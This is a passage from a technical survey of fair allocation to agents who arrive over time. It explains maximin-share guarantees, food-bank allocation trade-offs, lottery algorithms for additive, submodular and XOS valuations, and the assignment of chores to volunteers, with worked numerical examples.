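which means that the ratio of $p_k$ to the expression in brackets must grow without limit as $n$ grows. The condition ensures that the savings from bags cover the spare bundles. The savings are about $\eta n'p_k/2$, and the number of spare bundles is at most $n'^{\varepsilon}\sqrt{kn'}$. The expression in brackets comes from comparing the two when $n'$ is as small as it can be, about $n/k$.

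With a million agents and ten types, $k/\sqrt n$ is 1%, so the rarest type should make up well over 1% of arrivals. The rarest type's probability can't exceed $1/k$, so the condition also requires the number of types to grow more slowly than $n^{1/4}$, which is about 32 for a million agents.

The analysis does not go beyond 1/2 because a bag can be worth almost twice the target to a type that doesn't get it. Kulkarni and colleagues give an example showing that their algorithm can do no better. Suppose 1,000 agents share 2,000 goods, each worth almost exactly half a maximin share to every type. With a target noticeably above 1/2, every bag needs two goods, so there are only 1,000 bags, exactly one per agent.

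This weakness comes from the reserves, not the random model. In that example, the goods can be paired so that every pair is worth a full maximin share to every type. If each arrival received one of these pairs, everyone would get a full share, whatever order they arrived in.

The algorithm can also fail for every positive fraction of MMS if the rarest type is too rare. Suppose 1,000 agents remain, an expected 1% of them from the rare type, and the common types all want nearly the same 999 goods. With 990 common agents expected, the algorithm has only nine spare goods to split among separate safety margins for each common type. A single reserve shared by all the common types would almost certainly be enough, because it would run short only if no rare agent came. Neither example rules out a better algorithm, and when everyone is present, large groups can be given nearly their full MMS.

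### Learning the probabilities and predicting the values

If the allocator doesn't know the probabilities, she can estimate them from early arrivals. Kulkarni and colleagues use slightly more than the first $n^{2/3}$ of $n$ agents, or about 10,000 out of a million. That is enough to estimate each type's probability to within about half a percentage point. However, she has to serve these agents before she knows the distribution.

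She therefore sets aside a random part of the stock for the early agents and allocates it with the $1/k$ algorithm, which needs no probabilities. This part is large enough to make up for the factor $1/k$. With four types, each good goes into it with probability 8%, although the early agents are only 1% of the total. Their maximin share of this part alone is then at least about four times their original one, so a quarter of it is close to a full original share. A concentration bound shows that the random split almost certainly leaves both parts with nearly their expected value for all types at once. If enough goods have high value for everyone, each early agent just gets one of those goods.

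The later agents, who make up 99% of the group, are left with about 92% of the value. This loss disappears as $n$ grows, and the guarantee again approaches 1/2. The conditions are stricter, however. The number of types must now grow more slowly than $n^{1/9}$, which is less than 5 for a million agents.

The $k$ valuations may be predictions. Errors of up to a factor of $\beta$ then divide the guarantee by $\beta^2$, as they do when arrivals come in the worst order. One $\beta$ arises because the allocator may underestimate an agent's maximin share, and the other because she may overestimate the value of the agent's bundle. If the predictions may be off by a factor of two, a guarantee of 1/2 falls to 1/8.

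The proof considers one agent at a time, so it also covers agents of the same type whose values differ slightly. It doesn't cover a good that is worthless to an agent but has a small positive value on the list, because no finite factor describes that error. Kulkarni and colleagues leave open what is possible if each type comes with a probability distribution over valuations instead of a single valuation.

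### Envy and waste with divisible supplies

Random arrivals cause a different difficulty when supplies are divisible. Sinclair, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential Fair Allocation*, studied a food bank in New York State whose truck visits a series of sites. At each stop the staff see how many people have come and decide how much to give each of them. If the truck carries $B$ units and $N$ people come in total, the fair amount is $B/N$ each, but the staff learn $N$ only at the last stop. Suppose the truck carries six units, one person comes to the first stop, and either one or two come to the second. The first person should get three units if one person comes to the second stop and two units if two come. No rule can always give the right amount, because the staff must choose before they know which will happen.

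The staff can avoid envy by giving everyone the same cautious amount, but food will be left over. They can also use up the food by giving more at some stops than at others. Sinclair and colleagues proved that the two goals conflict. If no two people may differ by more than $L$, the expected order of waste over $T$ stops is at least

$$\min\{\sqrt T,\;1/L\},$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors.

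This is because attendance over the final $s$ stops varies by about $\sqrt s$ people, so the staff must hold back roughly that many extra portions. If fewer people come, the staff can use up the surplus only by giving each person up to $L$ more, which accounts for about $sL$ portions. That is less than the surplus when $s$ is below $1/L^2$, and about $1/L$ portions are left over.

Their algorithm, Guarded-Hope, achieves this trade-off with two portion sizes. The stock would cover the smaller one for everyone even if attendance were high, and the larger one exceeds it by about $L$. The staff give the larger portion whenever the remaining stock would cover the smaller one for a high turnout at all later stops. Over 1,000 stops, ignoring constants, always giving the smaller portion would waste about 32 units. Allowing portions to differ by 0.1 would reduce the waste to about ten.

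The same method handles several foods and several known types of people with linear preferences. The algorithm computes one fair division for high attendance and another for low attendance, and uses them as the lower and upper portions, respectively.

In this model, the loss from not knowing who will come becomes small relative to the stock as the number of stops grows, and so do the spare bundles in the indivisible case. The factor of 1/2 remains in that case because bags are filled with whole goods. Sinclair and colleagues note that whole units cause little loss in their model when supplies are large. This applies to thousands of identical tins but not to a depot where every good is different. The maximin share also does not measure waste, so an allocator can hold spare bundles without reducing her guarantee.

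Allowing a small amount of envy helps even more if new supplies keep arriving. Onyeze, Sinclair and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Fair Allocation With Replenishments*, consider a store that holds up to $M$ units, receives random donations and covers shortages from an outside source. With perfectly equal portions, the cost of overflows and shortages falls only in proportion to $1/M$. If portions may differ by $\Delta$, the store can give slightly more when it is well stocked and slightly less when it is not, and the cost can fall exponentially in $\Delta M$.

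### Small groups, rare types and changing demand

Guarantees for large $n$ are of little use for a depot with 20 households. With that many households in the two-type example, keeping the risk below 0.1% would require 18 bundles for type A and 15 for type B. The target would fall to 0.30, well below the guarantees of the algorithms designed for the worst arrival order.

Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that a moderate number of agents can be enough. They report that if $p_k\ge k/n^{0.2}$, the guarantee is 1/3 from 59 agents and nearly 1/2 from 7,195. But $p_k$ is at most $1/k$, so this condition requires $n\ge k^{10}$, which is at least 1,024 agents for two types, 59,049 for three and more than a million for four. With 7,195 agents, the condition can therefore hold for at most two types, for which the $1/k$ algorithm already guarantees 1/2.

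The example also sets $\varepsilon$ at 0.001, which makes the safety margins very thin. With 59,049 agents, three equally common types and no goods that are high-valued for everyone, at least one reserve would run out in about a third of cases. The exponential bound does not help at this scale, since $e^{-n^{0.0015}}$ is about 0.36 for both a thousand and a million agents. Wider margins would make the plan much safer but would require a lower target or a larger group.

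Rare types are hard to plan for at any scale. If the staff expect one household of some type, there is a 26% chance that two or more will come. To reduce the risk of a shortage to below 0.1%, the staff need five bundles for that type. With 100 such types, they would need 500 bundles for about 100 households.

The model also assumes that the probabilities stay the same. Suppose the share of type B in the two-type example rises from 40% to 50% halfway through. The expected number of type B households is then 450, which equals the number of bundles reserved for them, so the plan fails almost half the time. Estimating the shares from early arrivals would not reveal the change. If the staff could forecast it, they could reserve 600 bundles for type A and 500 for type B and still meet the same target, because the plan depends only on the total number of arrivals of each type.

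Forecasts are less useful when a few large requests dominate. In *Promoting Fair Online Resource Allocation with Indivisible Units*, Averbakh, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study identical units and random requests from several groups, where a single request may be for the entire stock. The allocator knows all the probabilities, which may change over time. When expected demand equals supply and all groups have equal priority, she can guarantee each group half of its expected demand on average. If the probabilities stay constant, she can guarantee at least 63%. Because these guarantees are averages, a group may still get nothing on a particular day.

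Arrivals may also depend on one another, as when a whole street comes to the depot together. Sinclair and colleagues allow for some dependence, such as the effect of weather on attendance, if the staff can still estimate future numbers closely from what they have seen. Their simulations with food-bank data don't test whether real demand is that predictable, because the researchers had only the average attendance at each site in 2019 and how much it varied, and drew the number of people at each visit from a normal distribution.

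## Allocating by lottery when nothing is known about later agents

Relief staff may have no useful list of types, for example after a disaster unlike any in their records. A deterministic rule can then guarantee almost nothing, but a lottery can do better against an oblivious adversary, who fixes every valuation before the draw.

In the example with 100 goods, agent 1 values every good equally and agent 2 values only two of them. Suppose the depot draws agent 1's bundle at random.

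| Goods drawn for agent 1 | Agent 1's fraction of MMS | Chance that agent 2 loses both her goods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/50 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/25 | 0.02% |
| 10 | 1/5 | 0.9% |
| 20 | 2/5 | 3.8% |
| 50 | 1 | 24.7% |

To get a fraction $c$ of her maximin share, agent 1 needs a fraction $c/2$ of the goods. Agent 2 then loses each of her two goods with probability $c/2$ and both with probability about $c^2/4$. If she loses only one, she still gets her full share from the other. Halving $c$ therefore cuts the probability that she loses both to about a quarter of what it was.

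### How often every lottery must fail

No lottery can avoid this. Suppose the adversary picks agent 2's pair of goods at random. Any bundle large enough for agent 1 contains both goods with probability at least about $c^2/4$. The lottery therefore fails at least this often on average over all pairs, so it fails at least this often for some fixed pair. This is an instance of Yao's minimax principle, which turns a limit on deterministic rules facing random inputs into a limit on lotteries facing fixed inputs.

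With a larger group, Chawla and colleagues prove that for any $c$ between 0 and 1, no rule can give every agent $c$-MMS with probability $1-c^2/5$ or more. In their example, the first of $n$ agents values all the goods, and there are enough goods that she needs at least two. The other $n-1$ agents all value the same $n$ goods, which the adversary chooses at random. Each of them needs one of these goods, so the first agent can take at most one. If $c$ is small, each good she takes is one of these $n$ with probability about $c$, so the chance of failure is close to $c^2$. The simpler bound $c^2/5$ holds for every $c$.

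All the valuations in this example are binary, so the limit applies to every class of valuations in this section. In a large group, a lottery that fails at most 1% of the time can't guarantee more than 1/9 of MMS.

### Drawing one good from each bucket

Chawla and colleagues' lottery, Single-or-Sample, is designed to give each arriving agent enough while keeping the chance that she takes any particular good very small. Tossing a separate biased coin for each good, the obvious method, fails when there are many agents. Suppose 50 agents value 150 goods equally, and each remaining good goes to the arriving agent with probability 1/150. The first agent gets one good on average but has a 37% chance of getting none. The chance that all 50 agents get something is less than one in a billion.

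Drawing a fixed number of goods solves this problem, but a household may then draw ten bars of soap and no tent. Single-or-Sample therefore fixes the number of goods at each level of value. It uses the same kind of sorted buckets as Zhou's Single-or-Select but draws the agent's good from each full bucket at random.

Consider first an additive agent whose maximin share is 1 and who values no good at 1/12 or more. Each bucket holds $3n$ goods. As with Single-or-Select, the sorting ensures that her bundle is worth at least $1/(3n)$ of everything after the first bucket, and the first bucket is worth less than $3n/12$. If $R$ is the set of remaining goods and $A$ is her bundle, then

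$$v(A)\ge\frac{v(R)}{3n}-\frac1{12}.$$

The whole stock was worth at least $n$ to her. If goods worth $n/2$ remain, she gets at least $1/6-1/12=1/12$.

Each earlier agent took any given good with probability at most $1/(3n)$, so the good is still there with probability at least 2/3. Chawla and colleagues show that the remaining goods are worth less than $7n/12$ to her with probability at most $e^{-n/10}$. If no agent values any good at 1/12 of her share or more, all $n$ agents therefore get 1/12 of MMS with probability at least

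$$1-ne^{-n/10}.$$

This bound is useless for fewer than 36 agents, but it is about 66% for 50 agents and 99.5% for 100. It doesn't contradict the limit of $1-c^2/5$, because the later agents in that example each have a maximin share of one good.

### Goods that lose value in combination

The lottery also works for submodular valuations, under which a good's marginal value, the amount it adds to a bundle, never increases as the bundle grows.

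The algorithm forms the buckets one at a time. It fills the first with the goods worth most to the agent, gives her one of them at random and sets the others aside for later agents. It then ranks the goods not yet in a bucket by how much each would add to what she already has, fills the next bucket from the top of the new ranking, and continues until too few goods remain to fill a bucket. If a household's most valuable goods were all tents, ranking the goods only once might fill the first few buckets with tents, and the household would leave with several when it needs one. Ranking them again after each draw moves the other tents down once the household has one.

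To show that her bundle is valuable enough, we can compare it with the bundles in a division that gives her her maximin share. The remaining goods in each of those bundles are together worth at most the value of $A$ plus the marginal values of those goods outside $A$. The greedy order keeps these marginal values small, since a good in one bucket can add no more to $A$ than the draw from the previous bucket did. Summing over the $n$ bundles gives nearly the same inequality as before, with $4n$ in place of $3n$, 1/16 in place of 1/12, and the total remaining value of the bundles in place of $v(R)$. If that total is at least $7n/12$, she again gets 1/12. Submodular agents without large goods therefore have the same guarantee as additive agents.

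### Taking a single large good

An agent may value exactly $n$ goods at 1 each and the rest at 0. Her maximin share is 1, but even if she arrives first, she has only a 1/3 chance of drawing a good she values from a bucket of $3n$ goods. The full algorithm therefore lets her take her favourite remaining good, and nothing else, if it is worth at least 1/24 of her maximin share.

These single-good rounds can use up value faster than the draws do. If 90 of 100 agents each take one good, they may remove 90 of a later agent's initial 100 units of value. A draw from buckets of 400 goods would then give her very little of the remaining ten units. The algorithm therefore sets the bucket size to $4(n-t)$, where $t$ is the number of single-good rounds so far, which gives 40 in this case.

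Suppose a depot has one generator, 72 food parcels and 72 hygiene parcels for three households.

1. Household 1 values the generator at more than 1/24 of its maximin share and takes it. Now $t=1$, so buckets hold $4(3-1)=8$ goods.
2. Household 2 values each food parcel at 2, each hygiene parcel at 1 and the generator at 0. Its maximin share is 72, and no parcel reaches 1/24 of that, which is 3. The parcels fill nine buckets of food and nine of hygiene goods. The household draws one from each and gets a bundle worth 27, or 3/8 of its share. Buckets of 12 would have given it only 18.
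3. Household 3 values only the generator, the one food parcel that contains baby formula and the one hygiene parcel that contains nappies, at 1 each. Its maximin share is 1. Household 2 took each of the two parcels with probability 1/8 and both with probability 1/64. Household 3 therefore gets its full share with probability 63/64 and nothing otherwise.

### Why enough value survives

A rule may still leave later agents with nothing even if each good has only a small chance of being given away at each arrival. For example, if a rule gives the whole remaining stock to each arriving agent with probability $1/(4n)$, there is about a 22% chance that nothing is left after $n$ arrivals.

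Buckets make it unlikely that many goods disappear together, because two goods in the same bucket can't both go to the same agent. More generally, if the chance of taking any one good is at most $p$, then the chance that one agent's draw takes all of $s$ given goods is at most $p^s$. Chawla and colleagues prove that this holds even though later buckets depend on earlier draws, and that a similar bound holds across successive agents. These results lead to the same kind of exponential bounds that apply to independent draws. Chawla and colleagues couldn't rely on the usual theory of sampling without replacement because it needs a strong form of negative correlation between the goods, and they found examples in which changing the buckets destroys this correlation.

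Single-good rounds need separate treatment because an agent may choose her good in response to earlier draws. The proof tracks one future agent and the $n$ bundles in her maximin division, each with a weight of 1 spread over its goods. After every single-good round, the proof discards one bundle, choosing the one that lost the good if it has not already been discarded. The deficit is the number of remaining bundles minus the total weight of the goods left in them. A single-good round reduces the number of bundles by 1 and the total weight by at most 1, so it cannot increase the deficit. A draw from buckets increases the deficit by at most 1/4 on average, because the remaining bundles have total weight at most $n-t$ and the draw removes each good with probability at most $1/(4(n-t))$.

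Suppose that $\ell$ agents remain when she arrives, including her, and that $r$ earlier agents drew from buckets. The list then has $\ell+r$ bundles, and she gets 1/24 of her maximin share as long as the deficit is at most $5(\ell+r)/8$. The deficit is at most $r/4$ on average, so she gets less than this share only if the earlier draws were unusually bad for her. Chawla and colleagues show that the probability of this is at most $5^{-5\ell/8}$.

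| Place in the queue | Bound on the chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Last | 37% |
| Second from last | 13% |
| Third from last | 5% |
| Fourth from last | 2% |
| Tenth from last | 0.004% |

These bounds add up to less than 0.577 for any number of agents, so with probability at least 0.423, all the agents get at least 1/24 of their MMS in the same run. For comparison, Cohen and colleagues prove that when goods arrive over time, any lottery's chance of achieving even a weak approximation of EF1 can be exponentially small in the number of agents.

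Chawla and colleagues did not try to find the best constants, and a much simpler rule is better for a small stock of goods. Each agent, with additive valuations, takes her favourite remaining good, except the last agent, who takes everything left. When $\ell$ agents remain, there are $m-n+\ell$ goods left, together worth at least $\ell$ maximin shares to the arriving agent. Her favourite is therefore worth at least $\ell/(m-n+\ell)$ of her share. This fraction is smallest for the second-to-last agent, at $2/(m-n+2)$. With at most 46 more goods than agents, the rule always gives every agent at least 1/24 of her maximin share.

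### Moving the risk away from the last agents

Nearly all the risk falls on the last few agents, so leaving out a small number makes the rest much safer. If the algorithm gives nothing to a fixed set of $\lceil 2\ln n\rceil$ agents (ten when $n=100$), all the others get 1/24 of MMS with probability at least $1-1/n$.

The allocator can choose the ten at random, which gives each agent at least an 89% chance of a decent bundle and means the last agent no longer faces a much larger risk than the others. But every draw leaves ten agents with nothing, so this version never gives everyone a decent bundle. It suits a depot that cares more about each household's chances before the draw than about the final allocation.

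The allocator can also lower the standard slightly by running the algorithm as though there were 110 agents, ten of whom never come. With probability at least $1-1/110$, all 100 real agents then get 1/24 of what they could secure by dividing the goods into 110 bundles. The earlier limit doesn't apply to this standard because the later agents in its example value only 100 goods, so any division into 110 bundles leaves at least one bundle worthless to them.

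### Agents who misreport

The guarantee for a truthful agent holds whatever the other agents do. A dishonest agent can take a good that someone else needs, or arrange her buckets misleadingly. But she can take at most one good without a draw, and a draw gives her any particular good with probability at most $1/(4(n-t))$. The proof holds for any behavior by earlier agents within these rules, even if they respond to previous draws.

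An agent protects her guarantee if she takes a single good when one meets the target and otherwise ranks the goods truthfully. This safe strategy isn't always her best choice. Suppose two agents share 48 goods and the first values them equally. Her maximin share is 24 goods, so each good is worth 1/24 of it, which meets the target, and the safe strategy gives her one good. If she pretends that no good meets the target, she draws from six buckets of eight and leaves with six goods. Her gain doesn't weaken the second agent's guarantee.

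Agents only say whether they want a single good and, if not, rank the goods as the draw proceeds, so they don't have to report numerical values. But following the safe strategy requires knowing the agent's maximin share, which is hard to compute. For submodular valuations, a known fast method gives an estimate of at least a third of the share, and using that estimate lowers the guarantee from 1/24 to 1/72.

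### A stronger lottery for additive goods

Li, Wang and Wu give a better rule for additive goods in an appendix to *Randomized Algorithm for MMS Allocation of Chores with Online Agent Arrivals*. Their rule also lets an agent take a single good that meets her target. Otherwise, it first gives her the same small fraction of every remaining good, then uses random choices to turn the fractions into whole goods.

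The algorithm works on two goods at a time. Suppose an agent values a tent at 4 and a stove at 2, and has 1/4 of each, so her fractions are worth 1.5 in total.

- With probability 2/3, her fraction of the tent rises to 3/8 and her fraction of the stove falls to 0.
- With probability 1/3, her fraction of the tent falls to 0 and her fraction of the stove rises to 3/4.

Both outcomes are still worth 1.5 to her, and her average fraction of each good is still 1/4. Each step decides whether she gets at least one of the goods. When only one good is still fractional, a final draw decides whether she gets all of it. The value of her bundle therefore differs from the intended value by less than the value of one good, and each good still has the same small chance of going to her.

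If $\ell$ agents remain, the fraction is $3x/\ell$, where $x$ is the target. The last agent gets everything that is left. For any $x$ up to 1/15, every agent gets at least $x$ of her maximin share with probability at least

$$1-85x^2.$$

The probability is about 62% at $x=1/15$ and about 85% at $x=1/24$. The latter is twice the probability that Chawla and colleagues proved for submodular agents. For a failure rate of 1%, the rule guarantees 1/92 of MMS.

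The chance of failure must be at least about $x^2$ when $x$ is small and the group is large, so only the factor of 85 can improve. For a given chance of failure, the guaranteed fraction is within a factor of about nine of the best possible.

Under the same rule with other settings, the worst-off agent's fraction of MMS in each outcome averages at least 1/10 over the draws. Li, Wang and Wu also show that this average can't be much above 1/2 in a large group.

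In their example, $n$ agents share $2n$ goods. The first half of the agents value every good, so each has a maximin share of two goods. The second half all value the same $n$ goods, which the adversary chose at random, so each has a share of one. If any early agent gets fewer than two goods, she gets at most half of her share. If they all get two, they take at least half of the goods. Nearly half the time, these include more than half of the $n$ goods that the later agents value, so some later agent gets nothing she values. The exact limit is close to $1/2+1/\sqrt{\pi n}$, or about 0.56 for 100 agents.

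### Why XOS valuations are harder

An XOS agent values a bundle of goods by its best single use, so spreading her draws across many goods can leave her with a bundle worth almost nothing to her.

Suppose an agent sorts $n^2$ goods into $n$ groups of $n$ and can use goods from only one group. A bundle is then worth the largest number of goods it contains from any one group, so her maximin share is $n$. The greedy buckets of $n$ goods may coincide with these groups, in which case she draws one good from each and her bundle is worth 1.

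Chawla and colleagues' algorithm for XOS agents therefore draws all of an agent's goods from one bundle of her maximin division. It picks the bundle at random from those that still have at least half their value, sorts the bundle's goods into small buckets, and draws one good from each bucket. Agents can still take a single good that meets the target. For a target $\tau$ of at most 1/6,000, everyone gets $\tau$ of MMS with probability at least $1-1000\tau$, which is about 83% at the largest target. The target must also be at most $1/(4\log n)$, but this matters only for astronomically large groups.

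Under XOS valuations, a single bad draw can cause failure, because an agent may need all her goods from the same group. Chawla and colleagues show this by changing their earlier example so that the first agent's goods fall into $n$ groups of slightly more than $1/c$ goods each. She can use only one group and needs two goods from it. The later agents value everything in about a fraction $c$ of the groups, chosen at random, and can spare only one good. The allocator fails if it picks one of these groups for the first agent, which happens with probability about $c$. In the additive case, it failed only if two separate draws went wrong, which happened with probability about $c^2$. For XOS valuations, no rule can give everyone $c$-MMS with a probability of $1-c/3$ or more.

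When there are very many agents, no lottery can give everyone a constant fraction of MMS with even a constant probability. Chawla and colleagues prove this, with significant help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, by having the agents arrive in rounds. Agents in each new round need goods from randomly chosen parts of what the previous round wanted. Some of these parts have already lost goods, and each round removes more, until some agents in the last round can't reach the target. The number of parts roughly squares from one round to the next, so $n$ agents allow only about $\log\log n$ rounds. As $n$ grows, the chance of giving everyone $2/\log\log n$ of MMS falls to zero, although an allocator who knew the whole sequence could give every agent her full MMS.

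This limit matters little at practical sizes, since $\log\log n$ is below 5 even for a million agents, but it shows that XOS valuations differ in principle from submodular ones. When all agents are present, the guarantees for the two classes are much closer. *Toward Constant-Factor Maximin Share Guarantees for Subadditive Valuations* (Li and Sun, 2026) proves that 5/16 of MMS is always attainable for XOS valuations, and the best known guarantee for submodular ones is 10/27.

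| Valuations | Guarantee with everyone present | Lottery for agents who arrive in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 7/9 | 1/15 with probability 62% |
| Submodular | 10/27 | 1/24 with probability 42% |
| XOS | 5/16 | 1/6,000 with probability 83% |

### Combining a lottery with a list of types

If the allocator has a list of $k$ additive types, she can choose between a deterministic rule that uses the list and a lottery that fails with some small probability $\delta$. Zhou shows that the best fraction of MMS she can guarantee is, up to constant factors,

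$$\max\Big\{\frac1{\sqrt k},\ \sqrt\delta\Big\}.$$

The first term is the deterministic guarantee. The second comes from a version of Single-or-Select that draws a random good from each bucket. A lottery therefore improves the order of the guarantee only if $\delta$ is much larger than $1/k$.

The example with 100 goods and all 4,950 pairs on the list shows where this threshold comes from. The first agent needs at least two goods to get more than 1/50 of her share, and even a uniformly random pair fails for each possible second type with probability 1/4,950. If the allocator can't accept that risk, the lottery is no better than a deterministic rule. An allocator who can accept a 1% risk can give the first agent ten goods drawn at random, which is 1/5 of her share.

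Zhou's formula omits large constants, so the explicit bounds are more useful for choosing a method. With a failure rate of 1%, Li, Wang and Wu's lottery guarantees 1/92 of MMS without a list of types. The $1/k$ algorithm guarantees at least as much for up to 92 types, and it never fails. For longer lists, no known general deterministic guarantee matches the lottery's. With 17,206 or more types, no such guarantee is possible, because the upper bound from pairs of goods is lower than the lottery's guarantee.

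A lottery that never fails gives the allocator no advantage over a deterministic rule. Every deterministic rule the lottery might select must also work on every sequence, so she could use one of those rules instead.

### When the adversary sees the draws

None of these guarantees holds against an adaptive adversary. In the example with 100 goods, even if the depot draws ten goods for agent 1 at random, an adversary who sees the result can make agent 2 value exactly two of the ten.

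Zhou proves that the same happens with any list of types, by working backwards from the last arrival. Suppose no deterministic rule can guarantee some target. Then at the start there is a type for which every bundle either misses the target or leaves the allocator in another position from which she can't guarantee it. The adversary sends an agent of that type, sees which bundle the agent receives, and repeats the process. The allocator's random choices affect only which losing position comes next, so the adversary can make her fail every time. Even a lottery that has to succeed only 1% of the time therefore can't guarantee a higher target than a deterministic rule can.

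This is compatible with the protection against dishonest agents. Earlier agents may see the draws and respond in any way, as long as the protected agent's valuation doesn't depend on what they took.

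## Handing out tasks to volunteers as they arrive

Volunteers who arrive late at a campus event where every task has to be done may find too much work left, whereas households who arrive late at a relief depot may find too few goods. The model is otherwise the same as for goods, with $n$ volunteers, and the last one does whatever tasks remain.

Li and colleagues point out that a volunteer's cost is never more than $n$ times her maximin share, even if she does every task. This is because she could divide all the tasks into $n$ bundles that each cost her at most her share. An organiser can therefore achieve a factor of $n$ by giving every task to the first volunteer, since the others then have no cost. *Online MMS Allocation for Chores* (Song, Tao and colleagues, 2025) makes the same observation about tasks that arrive one at a time for a fixed group. Goods have no such guarantee, because an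 agent who gets nothing receives none of her share. The question for tasks is how far below $n$ the organiser can bring the factor.

### Two volunteers and 100 tasks

Without information about later volunteers, a deterministic rule can hardly improve on a factor of $n$ when there are enough tasks. Suppose there are two volunteers and 100 tasks, each with a cost of 1 to volunteer 1, so her maximin share is 50. If she leaves at most one task, she does at least 99, almost twice her share. If she leaves two or more, volunteer 2 may find that exactly two of those cost 1 each and all other tasks cost nothing. Volunteer 2's share is then 1, because she could put the two costly tasks in different bundles, but she has to do both.

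| Tasks for volunteer 1 | Her factor | Volunteer 2's factor in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2 |
| 98 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 99 | 1.98 | 1 |
| 100 | 2 | 0 |

The best guarantee the organiser can give in this example is 1.98, and this figure approaches 2 as the number of tasks grows. The problem here comes from the tasks that the first agent leaves, whereas in the corresponding example for goods it comes from the goods that she takes.

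For larger groups, Li and colleagues repeat this step with every arrival. Each new volunteer rates every remaining task as a burden of 1 and every task already assigned as a burden of 0. If $r$ tasks remain, her share is $r/n$, rounded up. A rule that guarantees a factor of $\alpha$ can therefore give her at most about a fraction $\alpha/n$ of what remains, and the last volunteer must do everything left over.

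Forcing a factor near $n$ this way takes an enormous number of tasks, because a rule with a generous target can give each volunteer nearly everything that remains. With ten volunteers and a guaranteed factor of nine, each volunteer can take 90% of the remaining tasks, so the number left shrinks tenfold with every arrival. Breaking the guarantee requires ten costly tasks to be left for the last volunteer, so the sequence must start with ten billion. With 100 tasks, an organiser can handle the same sequence by giving each volunteer up to three times her share. The number left falls from 100 to 70, 49, 34, 22, 13, 7, 4, 1 and 0, and the tenth volunteer has nothing to do.

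### Taking several bundles at once

Li and colleagues turned this observation into a rule that works for any subadditive costs. When a volunteer arrives, the organiser finds a division of all the tasks into $n$ bundles that each cost her at most her share. She then takes the $\ell$ bundles that contain the most unassigned tasks. This costs her at most $\ell$ times her share and removes at least a fraction $\ell/n$ of the remaining tasks. After $n$ volunteers, the number of tasks left is at most

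$$m\Big(1-\frac{\ell}{n}\Big)^n\le m\,e^{-\ell}.$$

If $\ell = \lceil \ln m \rceil + 1$, this is less than one task, so no tasks are left. With 100 tasks, every volunteer takes six bundles and the factor is at most six, however many volunteers come. With a million tasks, the factor is at most 15.

The organiser can do better if the volunteers fall into a few types. Suppose she knows that there are at most $k$ types but not what they are. Each volunteer takes $k$ bundles from a division shared by everyone of the same type. At least one type has $n/k$ or more members, who together take all $n$ bundles of their division, so every task is assigned and the factor is at most $k$.

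If she doesn't know $k$, she has to start with small assignments, since all the volunteers may turn out to be alike. She then raises the number of bundles to $f(r)$ once $r$ types have appeared. Volunteers whose type was the $r$-th to appear take at least $f(r)$ bundles each, so fewer than $n/f(r)$ of them can come before they have taken everything. The rule works if these limits add up to less than $n$, which requires the sum of $1/f(r)$ over all $r$ to be small. The sum of $1/(r\log r)$ grows without limit, but with a slightly higher power of the logarithm it converges. Up to constant factors, the guarantee is therefore

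$$O\big(\min\{n,\;k\log^{1+\varepsilon}k,\;\log m\}\big)$$

for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$.

The same sum shows why the organiser can't do much better. An adversary starts with $n/(2f(1))$ volunteers who find every task costly. A rule that guarantees a factor of $f(1)$ for a single type can give them at most half the tasks. The adversary then sends $n/(2f(2))$ volunteers who find only the remaining tasks costly, and at least a quarter of all the tasks are left after them. If the sum of $1/f(r)$ grows without limit, the adversary can continue until all $n$ volunteers have come and tasks still remain. Li and colleagues conclude that no deterministic rule can achieve a factor of smaller order than $\min\{n, k\log k, \log m\}$, even when every task costs 0 or 1.

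For subadditive costs, having volunteers arrive in turn does little harm, because the best known guarantee with everyone present is also of order $\min\{n,\log m\}$. Even with everyone present, it can be impossible to keep every volunteer within her share. Suppose two volunteers have to sweep and mop two floors. Volunteer 1 minds only how many floors she visits, and volunteer 2 minds only how many different tools she carries, at a cost of 1 each. Both have a share of 1. To stay within their shares, volunteer 1 would have to keep to one floor and volunteer 2 to one tool, which would leave the other job on the other floor undone. With additive costs, arriving in turn makes a much larger difference, because an organiser who sees everyone at once can guarantee that no volunteer's cost exceeds 13/11 of her share.

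### One partition for every type

An organiser who knows the $k$ possible cost functions can prepare more precisely. For additive costs, Li and colleagues divide the tasks into $n$ bundles before anyone arrives, so that every bundle is acceptable under all $k$ cost functions. They call this a universal partition. Each volunteer then gets any remaining bundle, and the organiser doesn't need to ask which cost function she has.

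A simple version achieves a factor of $k+1$. It scales each type's costs so that the type's share is 1. No single task then costs any type more than 1, because some bundle has to contain it. The method adds tasks to a bundle until the bundle's cost, summed over all types, exceeds $k$. Before the last task was added, the bundle cost each type at most $k$, so the finished bundle costs each type at most $k+1$. The total cost of all tasks, summed over all types, is at most $kn$, and each finished bundle accounts for more than $k$ of it, so $n$ bundles are enough.

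Random assignment gives much better bundles when there are many types. If each task goes to one of the $n$ bundles at random, a bundle's average cost to each type is at most 1, and large deviations are very rare. But all $n$ bundles must be acceptable to all $k$ types, and these $kn$ conditions lead to a factor of order $\log(kn)/\log\log(kn)$. Li and colleagues remove the dependence on $n$ by building the bundles one at a time. At each step they only check that the new bundle and the remaining tasks are acceptable to all $k$ types, which gives a factor of at most $12\log k$. As in Zhou's algorithm for goods, an organiser can replace the random choices with deterministic ones that do at least as well as the average.

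Zhou proved that for goods, the best possible guarantee with $k$ known types shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt k$, so a long list of types weakens the guarantee much less for tasks. But because of their constants, both logarithmic bounds are weaker for an event with 100 tasks than the factor of six that requires no list. The bound of $12\log k$ improves on the uninformed rule only if there are more than roughly $k^{12}$ tasks.

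A universal partition must also work for types that never appear. Li and colleagues constructed lists in which, for any $q$ tasks, some type with a share of 1 finds all of them costly, where $q$ is of order $\log k/\log\log k$. If there are $qn$ tasks, one of the $n$ bundles must contain at least $q$ of them, so it costs some type at least $q$ times its share. This limit doesn't apply when the organiser sees each volunteer's type before choosing her tasks. In that case, the only known limit that grows with $k$ is of order $\log\log k$. It comes from listing all $2^m$ types with costs of 0 or 1, so the organiser learns nothing from the list.

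### Keeping the remaining tasks safe

If costs are binary and there are no more types than volunteers, the organiser can keep each volunteer's cost within three times her share. After seeing who has arrived, the organiser gives that volunteer every remaining task that costs her nothing, plus some of the costly ones. Only this volunteer has to find the bundle acceptable, but the tasks left over must suit every type. Li and colleagues call this leftover set a universal residual.

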